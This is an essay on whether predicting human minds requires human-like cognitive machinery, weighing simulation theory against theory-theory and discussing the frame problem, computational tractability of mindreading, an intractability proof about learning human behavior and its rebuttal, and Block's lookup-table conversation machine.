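# Whether Modeling Human Minds Requires Human-Like Cognitive Machinery

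## The question and the two accounts of mindreading behind it

In philosophy and psychology, mindreading is the everyday ability to work out what someone believes, wants, feels or is about to do. It is also called folk psychology, mentalizing or theory of mind, and almost everyone past early childhood has it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*.

Two accounts of how people read minds have competed since the 1980s. Simulation theory holds that people mainly run their own mental processes on pretend inputs, while theory-theory holds that they mainly apply a body of knowledge about how minds work. The choice between them matters beyond human psychology. If running a human-like mind were the only workable method, an alien or a machine built differently could not model people well, however long it watched them. But it could in principle learn to do so if applying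 a body of knowledge is enough.

### One prediction, worked twice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Frank, who is standing outside the Central Café, wants a beer, and believes the café sells it. It is easy to predict that he will go in, but harder to explain how anyone knows this.

Suppose a friend of Frank's predicts his behavior by simulation. She doesn't want a beer and is nowhere near the café, but she can imagine wanting one and believing that the place in front of her sells it. She feeds this imagined desire and belief into the same decision-making system she uses for her own affairs, and it produces a decision to go in. Because the desire and belief are only imagined, she doesn't act on the decision but attributes it to Frank. Philosophers call this off-line simulation. The decision system runs as usual, but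 on imagined inputs and disconnected from action.

Now suppose she uses a theory to predict what Frank will do. She applies a rule that the encyclopedia lists as the law of the practical syllogism. Under this rule, a person who desires an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide to perform that action. Frank wants a beer and believes that walking through the door will get him one, so she can predict that he will decide to walk through it without having to imagine wanting anything herself.

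Theory-theorists say people know this rule tacitly, without reciting it to themselves. They compare it to grammar, where speakers can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks. Davies (1994) points out in *The Mental Simulation Debate* that cognitive scientists explain many abilities by tacit knowledge, so theory-theory began as the default. Simulation may be just as unconscious. Frank's friend might be aware only of the answer popping into her head, so asking her how she reached it won't tell us much about whether she used a theory or a simulation.

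The standard comparison for the two methods comes from two critics of simulation theory, Stich and Nichols (1992). In *Folk Psychology*, they imagine an engineer who wants to know how a new airplane will behave at a certain speed. The engineer can calculate the answer from the plane's specifications and aerodynamic theory, or build a model and watch it in a wind tunnel. The second method also takes a little theory, because the engineer has to decide which properties of the plane to copy, but it doesn't require calculating how the air will flow around the model.

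If an engineer only imagines a model plane in a wind tunnel, the imagined plane will do whatever her stored information about planes makes it do. Without such information, Stich and Nichols remark, a correct prediction "would be magic." Imagining a person might work the same way, from stored information about people. But simulation theory depends on the possibility that someone imagining another person can use her own working mind as the model, much as an engineer can test a physical model in a real wind tunnel.

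Stich and Nichols use the word "theory" to cover nearly any internally stored body of information about minds, whether or not it consists of sentences or rules. They explicitly include connectionist networks, which store knowledge in the strengths of the connections between simple units. They defined the term this broadly to keep their argument with the simulationists clear. Under their definition, a trained neural network that predicted people without running anything like a human decision system would count as using a theory, even if no one could identify any psychological laws by inspecting the network.

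Davies dates the modern debate to 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper in favor of simulation. Alvin Goldman joined them in 1989. The idea itself is older and appears in David Hume's and Adam Smith's writing on sympathy. Most researchers now accept some mixture of simulation and theory. As early as 1994, Perner's *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation* conceded from the theory-theory side that simulation is close to unavoidable for some problems and may be impossible for others. For example, the natural way to predict whether another English speaker will find a sentence grammatical is to judge the sentence oneself. Predicting what a drug will do to someone's mood requires information about the drug. Taking the drug oneself would be informative, but Heal doesn't count that as simulation. How much of ordinary mindreading relies on simulation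 and how much on theory is still unsettled, and the Stanford encyclopedia's 2017 revision does not predict what the final mixture will be.

### The suspension bridge

In 1987 Daniel Dennett raised an objection that, if correct, would make simulation a form of theorizing. Suppose a man pretends to be a suspension bridge and asks himself what he will do when the wind blows. His answer will depend on what he knows about physics. If he wrongly believes that no bridge can hold more than its own weight, he will imagine a two-ton bridge collapsing under a three-ton elephant. His prediction comes entirely from his theory of bridges, good or bad, and the pretending adds nothing. Dennett asked why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different.

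Heal and Goldman both answered that a person is a lot like another person, but nothing like a bridge. In a passage Davies quotes, Goldman sets two conditions. The process that drives the simulation must be the same as the process in the target, or relevantly similar to it, and both must start from the same or relevantly similar states. If both conditions are met, the two processes end in the same state, and the simulator doesn't need a theory of what the process is or how it works. Frank's friend needs no knowledge of the psychology of decisions, provided that she makes them roughly as Frank does.

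In 1999 Frank Jackson objected that a simulator must assume other people resemble her, and that "human beings are psychologically similar" is itself a small piece of theory. Robins, in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, discusses a version of this assumption called the "Me-You Principle": if my mental life would go a certain way in some circumstances, then, other things being equal, so would yours. Many simulation theorists grant the assumption as background. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes only that the similarity must exist. Nobody has to know about it, just as salt needs no knowledge of chemistry to dissolve in water.

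That seems right about how the friend gets her prediction, but it gives her less help in deciding when to believe it. Simulation theorists themselves expect people to make egocentric errors, such as assuming that others know what they know, because keeping one's own beliefs out of the pretense takes effort. A simulator who doesn't know where her target differs from her can't correct for the difference. So she probably also needs some knowledge about people, if only to know what to change in the simulation.

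The distinction between the two accounts also collapses if simulating a mind counts as having a theory of minds. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being able to disconnect their own heart, give it pretend inputs and read off the result. Someone with this ability could simulate climbing three flights of stairs to predict that another person who has just done so has a heart rate of 120 beats a minute. On the account of tacit knowledge that Heal borrows from Davies, they would have a theory of hearts, because each working part of the heart shapes a whole family of predictions, as an axiom would. By the same reasoning, someone who gives their own mind pretend inputs to predict what others will think has a theory of minds.

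Robins accepts the collapse and thinks the debate should be given up, while Heal thinks it needs restating. Stich and Nichols had already stipulated that theory-theory wins if the information is stored anywhere other than in the system people use for their own practical reasoning. The label hardly matters to whether an outsider can model people. A predictor gets its answers either by running a mind of the human kind or in some other way. The second kind of predictor can be called an outside model, and the issue is how good one could be.

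### Alike in what respect?

Goldman's conditions contain the word "relevantly," which leaves open which kinds of resemblance count. The Stanford encyclopedia lists several ways in which one mental state can resemble another: in its functional role, its content, what it feels like, and its basis in the brain. The claim that only human-like machinery could model a human being might mean any of at least three things.

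The claim might be that the predictor needs the same *functional states*, which are states defined by their causes and effects. If seeing the café's sign produces a state that, together with a desire for beer, leads its owner to go in, that state functions as a belief, whatever its owner is made of. Or the claim might be that the predictor needs the same *processes*, meaning the same steps from one state to the next that a person would take. The material could still differ, since a brain and a computer can parse a sentence by the same procedure. The most demanding reading is that the predictor needs the same *feelings and body*, including a dry mouth, the pleasure of the first sip, and a nervous system like ours.

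A predictor can share a mental state with its target without sharing the process that produced it, as a thought experiment from the simulation literature shows. Lisa is looking at a yellow banana. Most people who want to picture what she sees would reuse their own visual system. Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner instead produces her image by applying an enormously powerful reasoning mechanism to detailed knowledge of how vision works. Her image resembles Lisa's experience, but the process that produced it is nothing like seeing. Rosanna's reasoning power is stipulated, so the case shows that this combination is coherent but doesn't establish whether any real predictor could have the resources to achieve it.

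Heal gives the other case. Suppose the mind contains two decision mechanisms. One takes real beliefs and desires and produces real decisions. The other follows the same logical principles but takes only imagined beliefs and desires and produces imagined decisions. Frank used his first mechanism to decide on his beer, and his friend uses her second to predict his decision. Her steps match his perfectly, but she isn't reusing the mechanism she makes her own decisions with. Heal concludes that a definition of simulation should not mention mechanisms at all.

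Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft objected in 2002 that one mechanism is more economical than two, and that imagined decisions plainly draw on people's real beliefs, which would be odd if the two systems were isolated from each other. Their view seems more likely to be true of the human brain, but Heal's case only has to be possible. Nothing in the description requires the second mechanism to be thirsty, and if it can follow Frank's reasoning because it works by the same principles, it's hard to see why a third mechanism, outside the skull and made of something else, could not.

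"Modeling a person" also has weaker and stronger senses. In the weakest, it means *predicting behavior*. Software with a month of records from a camera over a café door could predict that Frank will walk in at six without having any concept of beer. A stronger sense is *attributing mental states*, such as Frank's desire for a beer and his belief that he can get one at the café. This helps with prediction when circumstances change. If the café loses its license to sell alcohol and Frank hears about it, the software will still predict a visit based on his past ones, while anyone who knows what he wants and believes will expect him to walk past.

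People don't always take that step themselves. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, argues that most everyday explanations rely on shared facts. For example, people say that a woman stepped aside because there was a puddle, without adding that she believed there was one. Observers have to consider what someone did and didn't know only when, for instance, a man absorbed in his phone walks straight into the water.

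*Understanding* is the hardest of the three to define. It involves seeing why going in made sense to Frank, following his reasons as reasons, and perhaps knowing what it is to be thirsty. Heal (2003), in *Replication and Functionalism*, a reprint of her 1986 essay, contrasts two strategies for thinking about other people. One treats them as we treat stars or clouds, as complicated objects whose hidden insides we form hypotheses about. The other re-creates their thinking. Heal argues that the two lead to different styles of explanation. If she is right, a predictor could be excellent at the first and hopeless at the second.

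Combining three kinds of likeness with three grades of modeling gives nine questions, and there's no reason to expect them all to have the same answer. A system surely doesn't need a throat to predict Frank's movements, but it may well need something close to thirst to grasp what thirst is like. It's much less clear whether a system could track people's beliefs accurately without having anything that works like a belief. People who make sweeping claims in either direction tend to establish an answer for one pairing of likeness and modeling, then assume it holds for the others.

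### From how people do it to how it must be done

Goldman and most other defenders of simulation theory present it as a claim about how humans actually read minds. Davies likewise describes the central claim of theory-theory as an empirical claim about human practice. Even if the simulationists are completely right, it doesn't follow that simulation is the only possible way to read human minds.

Heal's unhooked heart is a good test case. If physiologists discovered that people estimate one another's pulse by running their own hearts off-line, cardiologists could still predict heart rates from measurements and textbooks as well as they do now.

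Heal limits her claim to what ordinary people do in ordinary life when they think about the thoughts of others. Whether anyone does or could do it differently is, she writes, "a further question." She also holds that simulation's place in our understanding of one another is an a priori truth, which reflection can establish without experiments. Stich and Nichols, who prefer to let experiments decide, disputed this in a later reply, *Rethinking Co-cognition*. But even if Heal is right, this truth is only about how people understand one another. She has some sympathy for a bolder thesis, that no future science could remove the need to simulate, but in 1994 she said she had not yet made it plausible.

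Gordon's argument from economy has a similar limit. He asks why a system would develop a general theory of systems like itself when it could simply use itself as a stand-in. This is a good reason to expect evolution to have favored the less demanding method, but it applies only to systems that are already enough like the ones they model. A system unlike us would have to acquire its knowledge of human minds in a more demanding way, and how many resources that would take is a separate question.

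Theory-theory doesn't make the task easy for an outsider either. If people rely on a body of knowledge about minds, then that knowledge exists in some form, which is encouraging, but nobody has managed to write it down. Goldman complained that philosophers' attempts to state its laws were vague or inaccurate, and Stich and Nichols could only answer that the same is true of attempts to state the rules of grammar. They also suppose that natural selection gives children a lot of help, through innate knowledge or special-purpose ways of learning. An outsider lacks that help but might make up for it with much more evidence, as language models (neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text) seem to do to some extent.

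Arguing from simulation theory that a good outside model is impossible therefore requires another premise, that no body of knowledge about minds could do what running a mind does. The reply to Dennett doesn't establish this. Heal and Goldman showed that a predictor similar enough to its target can manage without a theory, but not that a dissimilar predictor can't manage with one. Dissimilar predictors sometimes do very well with a theory, as engineers do when they predict how a bridge will behave. The most serious argument for the premise is Heal's, that no theory could pick out, from everything a person believes, the few things relevant to that person's next thought.

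## The argument that only a similar mind can predict a mind in reasonable time

Suppose Frank is on his way to the Central Café for a beer when he hears that the number 4 tram has stopped running. He believes that his brother takes that tram home, that his brother has no umbrella and that it is about to rain, so he turns back to get his car. To predict this, an observer would have to pick those three beliefs out of the many thousands Frank holds, though none has any obvious connection with the café.

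This difficulty can be turned into an argument that only a mind like Frank's could predict him:

1. To predict what someone will think or do next, a predictor has to find which of that person's beliefs and desires bear on the matter.
2. Any belief might bear on it.
3. No finite theory that anyone could know specifies which ones do.
4. A thinker similar to the person finds the relevant beliefs by thinking the matter through.
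5. So only a similar thinker can predict the person in reasonable time.

Steps 2 and 3 come from what early AI researchers named the frame problem. A program that reasons about moving a cup has to work out what the move leaves unchanged, such as the color of the cup and the height of the ceiling, and its programmers can't write a rule for every such fact. Philosophers widened the term to cover the general problem of how a thinker finds the few facts that matter without checking all the others. Jerry Fodor thought human belief made this especially hard, because anything a person knows can turn out to be relevant to anything else. A mindreader also faces this problem, because predicting what Frank will do requires working out that he will notice that the tram matters.

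Heal raised the frame problem against theory-theorists in 1994. She complained that their examples of mindreading were trivial and schematic, so they had never had to explain how people could use a theory to handle background knowledge or the clause "other things being equal." If people do predict one another by theory, then small children tacitly know a solution to the frame problem that nobody has managed to state.

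Heal's alternative starts from the ordinary ability to think about possibilities. Wondering "what if it rains?" uses the same capacity as judging that it is raining, with a little extra sophistication. Nobody supposes that people have separate theories of actual and possible weather. Heal argues that thinking about Frank's thought that it will rain similarly extends the ability to think about rain. She later called this co-cognition, meaning thinking about the same subject matter as the other person. She accepts that mindreaders may know some general truths, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But she thinks that predicting Frank's decision from his beliefs about trams and umbrellas requires entertaining those thoughts and seeing where they lead.

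Heal's claims are weaker than the five-step argument. Even within everyday mindreading, she describes only the "central and usual case." She suggests that a full defense of simulation might include the claim that no humanly knowable theory could deliver such specific predictions, but says she won't try to establish it. So step 3 is a conjecture, and step 5 goes beyond what she argued for in that paper.

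### Pam and Jack

Nichols and Stich's *Rethinking Co-cognition* presents a case meant to show that a predictor need not be able to think the thoughts it predicts. Pam belongs to an exotic New Age religion, and Jack is an atheist who knows nothing about it. Jack learns that Pam believes three things about their acquaintance Sam: that Sam's karma has undergone prigilation to his nsisim, that his kong has been "debinating" him from a hostile bekong, and that the bekong is trying to undermine his Clear. Jack has no idea whether Pam expects Sam to lose his Clear.

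Then he hears four more of her beliefs:

- People whose karma has undergone prigilation to their nsisim are no longer karmafied.
- Kongs don't debinate people who aren't karmafied.
- In Sam's group, only a person's own kong can debinate them.
- Hostile bekongs succeed unless something debinates their victim.

Jack can now work out that Sam's kong won't debinate him, because Sam is no longer karmafied. Nothing else can debinate him, so the bekong will succeed and Sam will lose his Clear. Jack has predicted Pam's conclusion without understanding it or any of the beliefs that led her to it.

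Heal answered that Jack still grasps the logical form of Pam's thoughts, the "only" and the "unless," and so co-cognizes with her in a skeletal way. Nichols and Stich therefore removed the logic too. Cam belongs to another sect, whose language has two connectives, written \* and %, that Jack can't translate. Jack knows only one rule. Once a member has held a belief of the form "p \* q" for over three days, or has held one at full moon, a belief of the form "%q" follows. Cam has believed a sentence of the first form for weeks, so Jack can use the rule to write down the sentence that Cam will now accept, without following Cam's reasoning himself.

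Nichols and Stich conclude that co-cognition isn't strictly necessary for thinking about other people's thoughts. They accept the weaker claim that everyday mindreading would fail without it, and they doubt that anyone has ever denied this. For example, if Stich wants to know what Nichols will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789, the obvious method is to add them himself.

They are right about strict necessity, but Jack had a lot of help. His informants gave him seven of Pam's beliefs, and he needed all seven, even the one about the kong, from which he learns that the bekong is hostile. Whoever picked those seven out of everything else Pam believes had already done the hard part. If Jack had received ten thousand of her beliefs in random order, searching them for words like "karmafied" would have helped somewhat. That method wouldn't work on Frank, whose beliefs about his brother's umbrella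 share no vocabulary with beer. So the case shows that someone can follow a line of thought from outside, but it doesn't explain how they would find the relevant beliefs.

### Can a system know what is relevant if nobody can say what is?

Finiteness can't rule out a theory of relevance, because Frank's brain is finite and it got from the tram to the umbrella. Heal's phrases "humanly knowable" and "graspable, finitely statable" describe what people can take in or write down. A trained neural network doesn't depend on people being able to do either. Training adjusts a very large number of connection strengths until the network's outputs fit its examples, and anything it learns about relevance is spread across those connections. Its engineers couldn't write this out as a set of rules, but it would still be a theory under Stich and Nichols's broad definition.

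Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that mathematical results suggest large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the open question is usually whether a network can learn a given mechanism from the available data. Language models give some reason for optimism that networks can learn to judge relevance. Nobody gave them a list of which facts bear on which questions, yet they routinely answer questions that depend on unstated background knowledge. Predicting what will seem relevant to Frank is harder than finding what is relevant, though, because it also requires information about Frank.

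A defender of the argument might count a network with a human sense of relevance as a similar thinker, but has to say in advance which kinds of similarity matter. If any system that succeeds counts as similar because it succeeds, the conclusion is true by definition and rules nothing out. The five steps don't involve feelings or a body, so they could at most support a need for the same functional states or reasoning processes.

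Even that conclusion may be too strong. According to Heal, co-cognition works because people's thoughts tend to follow the connections between things in the world. If so, a predictor needs to be good at thinking about the things people think about, such as trams, rain and brothers, but it doesn't obviously need to be human. For example, a pocket calculator is enough to predict that Nichols will answer 1,368.

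Nichols and Stich object that prediction doesn't require as much truth as this explanation assumes. Pam and a fellow believer could predict each other perfectly well even though their shared religion is entirely false. They need the same starting beliefs and the same ways of drawing conclusions from them. This amendment makes similarity important again, but only similarity in what people believe and infer. Jack picked up enough of that by hearsay.

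Being human is more of an advantage in predicting people when they reason badly. If Nichols forgets to carry and writes 1,258, the calculator's prediction is wrong, and a person prone to the same mistake might do better, but only if she makes it on the same sum. To predict such errors, a good general reasoner would also need evidence about the mistakes people make, but it does not seem to need a human mind.

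### A simulator has to search too

According to step 4, a similar thinker finds out what is relevant by thinking the matter through. But before Frank's friend can simulate his decision, she has to choose which pretend beliefs to give her own decision system, since she can't include everything Frank believes. If she leaves out the brother without an umbrella, her simulated Frank goes into the café and has his beer. Choosing the beliefs therefore requires the same search for what is relevant that simulation was supposed to spare her. Heal's account doesn't cover this choice because, as Nichols and Stich note, she confines herself to how people reach further conclusions about someone when they already have information about some of that person's thoughts.

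The friend can use her own beliefs in place of Frank's wherever she has no reason to think they differ. She knows that it's about to rain, for example, and the rain may come to mind without effort. This saves her effort, but a theory can include the same shortcut. Nichols and Stich suggest that people's knowledge of psychology might contain a rule for assuming that others believe what they do. With either method, the friend still has to find the differences that matter. If her own brother drives to work, the closed tram line won't make her think of Frank's brother.

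Reasoning backward from behavior to its causes is harder still. Westra's *Spontaneous Mindreading* gives the example of someone who takes the metro instead of driving. He may want to protect the environment, save money on parking, or use a crowded platform to lose someone he thinks is following him. An observer who pretended to have each motive in turn would find that all of them lead to the metro. Simulation can test a candidate explanation, but it doesn't supply the candidates and can't choose between two that both predict the behavior.

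### How the possibilities multiply

Suppose the friend lists beliefs that Frank may or may not hold. Each added belief doubles the number of possible combinations, so three beliefs make eight combinations, ten make 1,024, and twenty make more than a million. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) shows how this kind of growth affects computing time. Its figures, some of which appear below, imply a speed of 100,000 steps a second.

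| Size of the problem (n) | Time for n² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 millisecond | 10 milliseconds |
| 20 | 4 milliseconds | 10.5 seconds |
| 50 | 25 milliseconds | 130,312 days |
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁷ years |

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n². A huge number of possibilities doesn't make a problem intractable. Twenty books can stand on a shelf in more than two quintillion orders, but a librarian can alphabetize them in a minute because she doesn't try every order. To show that a problem is intractable, theorists usually prove that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in a large family called NP. Nobody has found a fast general method for the hardest problems in that family, and most computer scientists believe there isn't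 one.

The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that mindreading would be intractable if people had to do it unaided. Any behavior fits indefinitely many pairs of beliefs and desires, as long as the observer adjusts the other attitudes they attribute to the person. His solution is mindshaping, a term he took from Matteo Mameli. People imitate one another, teach their children and enforce norms, which makes members of a group alike enough to meet one another's expectations.

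Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* traces this idea to an image of W. V. O. Quine's, in which people who grow up with the same language are like bushes trimmed into identical elephants, each with different twigs and branches inside. If the image is accurate, it counts against step 5, because an outsider could learn the shape of the elephants without having the same twigs. Zawidzki says that the solution lies outside human mindreaders, in the social world they have made.

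According to the same essay, there is probably no intractable problem to solve. In a standard test, a child sees a puppet called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. Another puppet, Anne, moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Zawidzki points out that someone might have told Sally about the move, and he thinks a child who had mastered the concept of belief would hesitate. The essay counters that the child can reasonably say "the basket" without ruling out every alternative, just as people can reasonably trust their eyes without knowing how reliable vision is.

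This seems right about what the child has to do, but it doesn't explain why the first answer that occurs to her is usually correct. Westra helps explain how she can be quick. Vision is a counterexample to many psychologists' assumption that a process with free access to everything a person knows has to be slow, since signals from brain areas that deal with concepts reach the visual cortex within about a tenth of a second.

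Zeppi and Blokpoel tested whether cultural uniformity would make mindreading tractable. They used a mathematical model called Bayesian inverse planning, which infers a person's most probable goals from their actions. Blokpoel and other colleagues had proved in 2013 that the model is intractable in general, and had worked out which restrictions on its inputs would help. Zeppi and Blokpoel matched these restrictions to things that culture might do:

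- Rituals might reduce the number of actions an observer has to interpret.
- Selective teaching and imitation might reduce the number of actions available to people at any moment.
- Habits and customs might limit how many goals someone pursues at once.
- Norms might make behavior less ambiguous, so that one explanation is much more probable than the rest.

The first three restrictions together don't make the model tractable. It becomes tractable if each goal has few possible values and either people pursue few goals at once or their behavior is unambiguous. A rough count shows why limiting the number of goals isn't enough without also limiting their values, and vice versa. Five goals with ten possible values each allow 100,000 combinations, while two such goals allow only 100. But two goals with a thousand possible values each allow a million.

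Every known way to achieve tractability therefore requires a short list of possible goals, and Zeppi and Blokpoel found no mindshaping process that provides one. Sharing goals isn't enough, because a group can share an enormous number of them. An observer could shorten the list by considering only the goals relevant to the situation, but deciding which goals are relevant brings back the frame problem.

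The result gives no advantage to similar minds, because an intractable problem is intractable for every solver, including a person who simulates. Since people predict one another in a second or two, they must be solving an easier problem, perhaps one that covers only the situations they usually meet. Accepting rough answers isn't guaranteed to help, because some intractable problems are just as hard to solve approximately. Guerzhoy similarly reads Fodor as arguing that the frame problem is intractable in general, but not that people can always solve it exactly. An outside model would only have to solve the easier problem that people solve.

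### What a mindreader with limited resources does best

Using one's own beliefs in place of someone else's saves effort. *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources* (Quillien and Taylor-Davies, 2026) works out when this is the best policy. In its simulations, an actor looks for an item in one of several boxes, and an observer predicts which box the actor will choose. The actor sometimes sees where the item is first placed, and the item sometimes then moves to a randomly chosen box without the actor's knowledge. The observer always knows the item's actual location, because it would track that for its own purposes anyway.

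The observer can't take in everything about the actor's situation, so it compresses the available information X into a summary Z and uses Z, together with the item's true location S, to predict the actor's choice Y. Quillien and Taylor-Davies looked for the compression that maximizes I(Y; Z | S), the information Z adds about Y when the observer already knows S. The information Z keeps about X, I(X; Z), can't exceed a capacity limit C.

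The best observers track what the actor believes when the limit is high, but when it is low, it is often best to record only whether the actor knows where the item is. Such an observer predicts that an actor who knows will go to the right box and that one who doesn't might go to any box. Quillien and Taylor-Davies call this policy factive because it relates the actor only to facts. It does well where false beliefs are rare. In their main example, there are three boxes, the actor sees the item hidden 20 percent of the time, and 5 percent of the time the item is then moved without the actor seeing, so the actor holds an outdated belief in about one round in a hundred.

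The policy also makes a mistake when the actor's belief is true only by luck. Suppose the actor sees the item go into a box, and then, while the actor isn't looking, the item comes out and goes back into the same box. A low-capacity observer no longer counts the actor's belief as knowledge, so it predicts that the actor might look anywhere. An observer with no capacity does better, because it always leans toward the item's real location. Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques also fail to predict what someone will do in this situation. Young children fit the model less well, because they tend to expect an actor with a false belief to search the item's actual location, whereas the low-capacity observer is nearly undecided.

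A control simulation by Quillien and Taylor-Davies provides the most telling evidence on whether a predictor needs a similar mind. When they penalized the observer for knowing the item's location, the factive policy no longer emerged. The policy had been efficient because it reused a model of the world that the observer already had. That is a reason for a predictor to know a lot about the world its targets live in, but a machine could have this knowledge without being built like a person.

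Quillien and Taylor-Davies suspect that people save effort on concepts in the same way, by assuming, for instance, that someone else's concept of an apple matches their own. A predictor with very different concepts couldn't save effort this way and would have to represent ours separately. The simulation doesn't show how much extra effort that would take. It involves one simple task in which the observer doesn't have to work out what the actor wants.

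### A proof that human-like behavior can't be learned

If an outside model has no human mind to start from, the obvious way for it to learn about people is from data about their behavior. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a proof that learning this from such data is intractable. The proof concerns attempts to build human-like AI, but it would apply to outside models too, since a program that produced the behavior people show in each situation could also predict that behavior.

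They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D of situations paired with human behavior. The data contain no errors, she may use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a program that does the job is guaranteed to exist. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that meets this standard:

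Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s is the set of behaviors a human might show in s. The fraction is the chance that a behavior picked at random is human-like. The program has to beat that chance by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success also shrinks no faster than that.

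The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples from a distribution and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts them perfectly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and if repeated attempts failed, the second almost certainly would. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so no such method exists.

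Van Rooij and colleagues write that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy" and will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however human it seems. They also hold that existing systems do not meet even the low standard in the formula.

That standard is low. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten letters. If a thousand of them were things a person might say in some situation, choosing at random would produce one about once in 141 billion tries. A program that gave a human-like reply one time in a hundred, however long the situations became, would pass easily. It's hard to believe that today's language models do worse. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that an intractability result concerns what happens as n grows, and that success on short situations proves little. But the result then doesn't rule out good prediction at any particular length, including the lengths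 that matter in everyday life.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) makes the more basic objection that the proof uses D in two different senses. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behavior in different situations. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. They have shown that no fast method can learn every such distribution, and computer scientists have known for decades that some efficiently computable functions can't be learned efficiently. For example, the "behavior" might be the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that it is practically impossible to recover. Nobody has shown that human behavior is hard to learn in this way.

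Guerzhoy illustrates the flaw in the proof by replacing human behavior with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then show that machines can't learn to classify those photographs, even though they can. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Perfect data make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to succeed on every possible distribution may make it much harder, so the proof doesn't establish a minimum difficulty for the real task.

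Repairing the proof would first require a mathematical definition of human-like behavior, which nobody has. Someone might instead argue that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so some human behavior is as hard to learn as anything a computer does. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the data include what people write down along the way. If the data leave it out, the task may become unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method better at some kinds of pattern than others. Convolutional neural networks, for instance, have biases that suit natural images. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behavior intractable to learn, not that it is tractable. The journal that published the original proof published his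 reply in 2026.

His 2026 paper on language model skepticism adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced human speech and thought. If no physical process could do this tractably, then either an exponentially unlikely event occurred, or the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution is false. This is a good reply to the claim that producing human-like minds is intractable by any route. It gives less support to the claim that an outside model could predict humans, because evolution didn't work by studying samples of human behavior.

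Whether a system can learn to predict people from samples of their behavior depends on how regular that behavior is. Mindshaping may matter more here than it did for inferring goals. If teaching, imitation and norms make people more uniform, they also make human behavior less like the arbitrary distributions in the proof, and any learner with enough examples can learn the resulting regularities.

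## What accurate prediction forces a predictor to contain

A predictor has to store the regularities in human behavior in some form, however it learns them, and that form might resemble a human mind closely or not at all. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a predictor with almost no resemblance to a human mind.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written a sensible reply to every sentence the other person could type, then a reply to every sentence that could follow, and so on for the full hour. During the conversation, the machine only finds its place among the stored exchanges and prints the next line. Block suggests that the programmers could write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give, perhaps deriving them from a psychological or physiological theory of her. He says the machine would have "the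 intelligence of a toaster," although its stored replies would predict what Aunt Bertha would say in any typed conversation of up to an hour.

Such a table couldn't exist in our universe. Block supposes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words. If the other party makes one remark, the table needs 10¹⁵ replies. Two remarks require 10³⁰, and six require 10⁹⁰, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. For an hour of conversation, Block counts every possible string of 100 sentences from the two parties and gets 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

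Longer messages make a lookup table even less feasible. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) estimates that there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages of up to 500 characters made mostly of common words. The observable universe contains only about 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes, the smallest regions of space that physicists have much use for, so a table with one reply stored in each still couldn't cover every possible opening message.

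Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a machine could converse from a lookup table. He estimates that speech carries about 17 bits of information a second, so each extra second of conversation multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. A table as large as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, would cover about 37 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times as wide would add 0.6 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the table reduces the limit to 27 seconds, and a table a mile in radius with a more realistic storage density would cover less than six seconds.

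None of this affects Block's argument, which requires only that the machine be logically possible. He is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and one coherent counterexample refutes a definition. His machine also shows that it is logically possible to predict a person without having anything like a mind at the time. But it doesn't show how an outsider could get such a predictor. Someone had already done the predicting when they worked out each entry, either by imagining being Aunt Bertha or by applying a theory of her.

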